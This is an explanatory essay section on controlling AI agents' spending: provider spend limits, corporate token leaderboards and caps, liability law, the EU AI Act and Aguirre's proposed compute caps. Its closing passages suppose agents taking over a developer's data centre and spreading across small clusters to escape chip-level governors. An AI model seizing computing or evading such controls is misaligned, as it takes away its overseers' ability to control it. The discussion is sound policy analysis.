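AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate limits for each cycle, task and day, with a check before every call. As spending nears a limit, the system should slow the agent before stopping it. This gives the team time to decide whether to spend more on the work, but only if someone gets an alert, because the slowdown otherwise looks like a stall.

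A limit at this level can also depend on what the agent did earlier. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an AWS feature that adds up an agent's purchases during a session and blocks the next one when the budget is gone. Suppose an agent may spend $50 per purchase and $200 per session. It can buy five items at $40 each, but the feature blocks the sixth, even though $40 is within the per-purchase limit.

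The team has to choose the $200 figure, and a team that doesn't pay has little reason to choose a low one. Charging the spending to the team's own project budget would help. Until recently, some large companies instead encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible.

### Rewarding people for using tokens

In early 2026, an employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the leaderboard listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left agents working for hours to increase their totals. Over 30 days, Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens, and the top user averaged 281 billion. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

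Nobody outside Meta knows what this cost. Munis estimates that the top user's tokens cost $1.4 million at $5 per million, a rate that would put the company's total at about $300 million. The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* estimates $900 million at list prices, or perhaps over $100 million with discounts. Agents mostly re-read cached text, which costs a small fraction of the normal price, so the list-price estimates are probably much too high.

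A leaderboard gives people an open-ended objective that is in one way worse than the broom's, because the broom gains less from each extra bucket, while an employee's lead disappears whenever a colleague uses more. Suppose two employees each use 10 million tokens a month and both double their use ten times to stay ahead. Each then uses about 10 billion, and neither has moved up a place. Before agents, such a contest could waste only the hours that people were willing to put in, but agents can keep running overnight.

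Amazon workers also gave agents meaningless jobs to raise their scores on a ranking called KiroRank, and these jobs increased the company's cloud costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* reports Amazon's reply that employees had built KiroRank as a test project and that it was never an approved tool. But an unofficial ranking can still influence people. According to Fortune (2026), several employees feared that managers watched their token use, even though the company had said it wouldn't count in performance reviews.

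Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as useful AI-generated code. This is a better measure because it counts results instead of consumption. But it still has no maximum, and an employee might be able to inflate it by splitting one change into several.

The best defence of heavy use came from Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, who said that his best engineer spends as much on tokens as the engineer earns in salary and is 5 to 10 times more productive. If spending twice as much produces five times the work, each piece of work costs 60% less, and a cap would be a mistake. But one manager's estimate for one exceptional engineer doesn't justify a minimum like the one Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested when he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. A minimum makes consumption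 the goal, and Nvidia benefits from higher consumption because it sells the chips that produce tokens.

### From leaderboards to caps

By summer, many companies had begun limiting AI use. Constantin (2026) lists AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart among them in *Tokenminimizing*. According to The American Bazaar, Uber had encouraged its staff to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked them by use. It then spent its whole annual AI budget in four months.

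Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber's new cap is $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool, so an employee with two tools can spend $3,000. Employees can exceed the cap with permission. Many articles describe the cap as $1,500 a month for each employee, without mentioning that it applies to each tool separately.

Tilo (2026), in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, reports that Apple cut its daily cap for some engineers to $200 in October and plans to go as low as $25 for some teams, with senior leaders approving exceptions. Accenture, a consulting firm, pays $29 per person per month for Claude from central funds and charges anything above that to project budgets. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, notes that Accenture denies having set a firm limit on its employees' access.

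Daily and monthly caps have different drawbacks. An agent that spent $272 an hour on tokens, the rate at which the DN42 agent ran up its cloud bill, would reach a $200 daily cap in 44 minutes and a $1,500 monthly cap in five and a half hours. With the daily cap, the engineer can work again the next morning, but so can the faulty agent, which can waste $6,000 in a month if nobody notices. The monthly cap limits the loss to $1,500 but may leave the engineer without the tool for weeks.

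A low cap also stops expensive work that is worth the money. In Zhu and colleagues' records, one coding session in a hundred cost $178 or more, over seven days' allowance at $25 a day. Microsoft found some workers spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month, against a median of $300, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000*. These workers may have been wasting tokens or doing the most valuable work in the company, and an employee cap restricts them either way. In the Chinese news report *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, Zhang writes that Databricks, a data company, sets no limit for its engineers, and warns that caps may also reduce the productivity companies were paying for.

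A shared budget can run out even when every user stays within their own limit. On business accounts with token-based billing, OpenAI applies each user's limit and the shared monthly budget independently. If 100 employees have limits of $500 each and share a budget of $20,000, 40 of them can use it all and leave the other 60 with nothing. The employer could reserve part of the budget for work that can't wait.

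### How many companies can stop an agent in time

Even a company that wants to limit spending may be unable to do so quickly. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of 107 enterprises by the news site VentureBeat. Of those surveyed, 21% relied solely on monitoring after the fact, such as reading logs, and could not stop spending in real time. Another 30% used limits built into their platforms, 25% had built their own gateways, and about a quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models.

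These shares add up to about 100%, so each respondent probably chose one main method. Sending work to cheaper models lowers the price of each call but doesn't end a loop. If the companies that chose this method have no other control, nearly half of the sample can't stop a runaway in time. However, some of the 21% may have prepaid accounts that would eventually run out.

The survey had only 107 respondents, so allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be between about 13% and 29%. The sample also may not represent companies in general. VentureBeat says in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* that participants in its June surveys selected themselves and all worked at organisations with at least 100 employees. VentureBeat reported an earlier figure of 27% in *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout*, but a six-point drop between samples of this size could easily be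 chance.

Respondents also described their controls but didn't test them. Many of the limits that Hou and colleagues found in agents' code didn't cover the loop, so some companies that believe they can stop a runaway agent are probably wrong. An operator can check by running a cheap test agent in an endless loop and measuring what it spends before the limit stops it.

### Providers and their default settings

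Model providers can stop an agent even when its owner's controls fail, but they earn money from the tokens it wastes. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that the contest to use tokens raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI. Default settings are the easiest place to look for the effect of this motive, because many customers never change them.

OpenAI's customers can set a monthly spending limit, but it blocks requests only if they also turn on enforcement, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*. An alert sends a message but doesn't stop the spending. Automatic credit purchases are on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing, according to OpenAI's *How can I set up prepaid billing?*, though customers can turn them off or cap them for each month. A customer who accepts the default and adds no limits can keep spending up to the maximum that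 OpenAI assigns to the account. For the highest tier, that maximum was $200,000 a month in October 2025, according to ea016 in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*.

By contrast, Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes automatic reloading as something the customer has to turn on, so a prepaid account otherwise stops when its balance reaches zero. Automatic purchases can fail, so turning them on doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps running. Two OpenAI customers, including RyanW in *Auto-recharge silently failed*, reported that theirs hadn't gone through, and the other customer's requests began to fail. Someone running an important service needs a low-balance alert with either default.

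Neither company refunds purchased credit, which expires after a year. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed requests, but it does charge if the customer's program disconnects from a request that would have succeeded. If an agent's timeout is too short and it keeps retrying, the customer can therefore pay for the same answer several times without receiving it.

When a limit acts late, the customer usually pays. OpenAI deducts the excess from the next purchase of credit, and Google makes customers responsible for spending during its ten-minute delay. Stephen and Babar add that Google enforces a cap on the whole billing account. That cap rises automatically as the customer spends more and builds a payment history, so it is a poor substitute for a limit based on what the work is worth.

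In *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, Baker (2026) counts five new or restored spending controls from OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google between June and August 2026. OpenAI had withdrawn its enforced limits and restored them on 22 July. Baker dates the withdrawal to earlier in 2026, but ea016 complained about it in October 2025, so customers had only alerts for at least nine months. Baker writes for Torii, a company that helps businesses manage their software, and argues that a seller can adjust such limits to suit its own billing.

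The return of the limits suggests that providers also have reasons to offer them. A customer who gets a shocking bill may leave or refuse to pay, and a company that can cap its agents' spending may be willing to run more of them. Google Cloud advertises its caps as protection against "a runaway model" or "an infinite loop". But each provider sees only its own charges. An agent that uses three providers with a $1,000 cap at each can spend $3,000, and only the company that owns the agent can see the total.

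Providers would have more reason to enforce caps quickly if they had to pay for any spending above them. They can shorten the billing delay, whereas customers can only guess how much to allow for it. A dishonest customer could exploit this rule by starting a thousand calls just before reaching the cap, so the provider would need to limit how fast an account can spend as it nears the cap.

### Who owes the money

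Contract law leaves most of the loss from a runaway agent with its owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Someone who gives an agent a cloud key has authorised the agent to use it, so an owner can't usually cancel a bill by saying that the agent rented too many machines. The DN42 operator's best hope would be for AWS to forgive some of the $6,531.

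The owner might instead blame the company that made the agent. A contract for a business service usually limits what the maker has to pay, and the owner would probably have to show that a fault in the product caused the loss, which would be hard if the agent had only followed a vague instruction. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Individuals can claim under it for injuries and for some damage to property and data, but not for purely financial losses, so a company couldn't use it to recover its token bill.

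Third parties such as Hugging Face never agreed to pay for OpenAI's tests, so they could try to recover their losses from OpenAI. Under ordinary negligence law, they would have to show that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness caused their losses. That is difficult when the company that ran the agents also holds most of the records.

### What public rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems and interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a safe halt. Few of the agents in the overspending cases would fall under this rule. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some infrastructure. An organisation using a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone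 them to December 2027 or later.

An ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk under the Act, and the Act doesn't require a token budget. A stop button also doesn't help if nobody is watching. Operators of any agent could still adopt the idea of a safe halt, since stopping an agent halfway through a batch of payments can do more damage than letting it finish.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It began by asking for comments on agent security and on how to identify agents and control what they may access. Better identification would help trace spending to individual agents, but it wouldn't limit how much they spend.

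Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

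That liability rule would help a victim like Hugging Face, but probably not an owner whose own agent overspent. Approval before release would have come too late in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of seeing the warning signs. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Capping computing itself

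A more drastic proposal would limit how much computing any AI system may use. In *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The caps are meant to prevent AI far more capable than people, at least until its developers can show that it is safe.

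Under the scheme, companies would register training runs above 10^25 operations. Chips in a cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. An international agency would later oversee the limits and could lower them as algorithms improve. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for harm even if they hadn't been careless. They could avoid this strict liability, for example by showing that their system is narrow, provably safe or well below the caps.

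These caps would do almost nothing about ordinary runaways. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so an agent would need about 100,000 of them to reach the running cap. At $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $300,000 an hour, about 1,100 times what the DN42 agent was spending. Even the threshold for requiring permission is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which would cost $3,000 an hour.

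Meta's company-wide token contest would probably have been legal too. Suppose each of its 60 trillion tokens took 2 × 10^12 operations, which is typical of a model that uses a trillion parameters (its learned numbers) for every token. Spread over 30 days, that is 4.6 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the cap. The real figure would be much lower, because a provider doesn't process cached text again from the beginning.

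The training cap has a different weakness, which is that capable models can be trained well below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used under 10^26 operations, at most a tenth of Aguirre's cap, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The loophole in the liability rules is more serious, because its threshold would be a tenth of the caps or lower. If the threshold were a tenth, many of the year's most capable models might be exempt from strict liability because they used so little computing in training, as long as they also ran slowly enough.

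Aguirre's way of counting would close part of this gap. It includes the computing used to prepare data and to train any larger model whose outputs the new model learned from, unless a person has significantly changed the material in between. A model's total could then be well above the figure its developer reports. But the total would be hard to audit because an investigator would have to trace the data back through several generations of models.

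Existing laws use similar thresholds to decide which models need attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Such a threshold is easy to apply as a first filter because developers can estimate a training run's size before it starts, but can measure the model's abilities only afterwards. Kaplan's figures suggest that the threshold should be combined with a test of what the model can do.

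The strongest argument for a cap on running models concerns a runaway far larger than any described so far, in which a developer's own agents take over much of its data centre. No bill would trigger a spending cap, and the developer might profit from letting the agents continue. An employee limit or a provider's default setting wouldn't help either, because the developer would be both the company and the provider. A limit built into the chips could still work, and inspectors would have few sites to check, since a cluster of 100,000 chips is expensive, uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Kaplan also writes that computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting it would still slow developers down even if algorithms kept improving.

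Agents that spread over many small clusters might escape such a limit, and so might a data centre in a country that refused to join. If the governor went offline or came under attack, healthy data centres would lose their permission to compute and sit idle. Aguirre's system would therefore need several independent governors and enough warning before permission lapses for running jobs to save a checkpoint.
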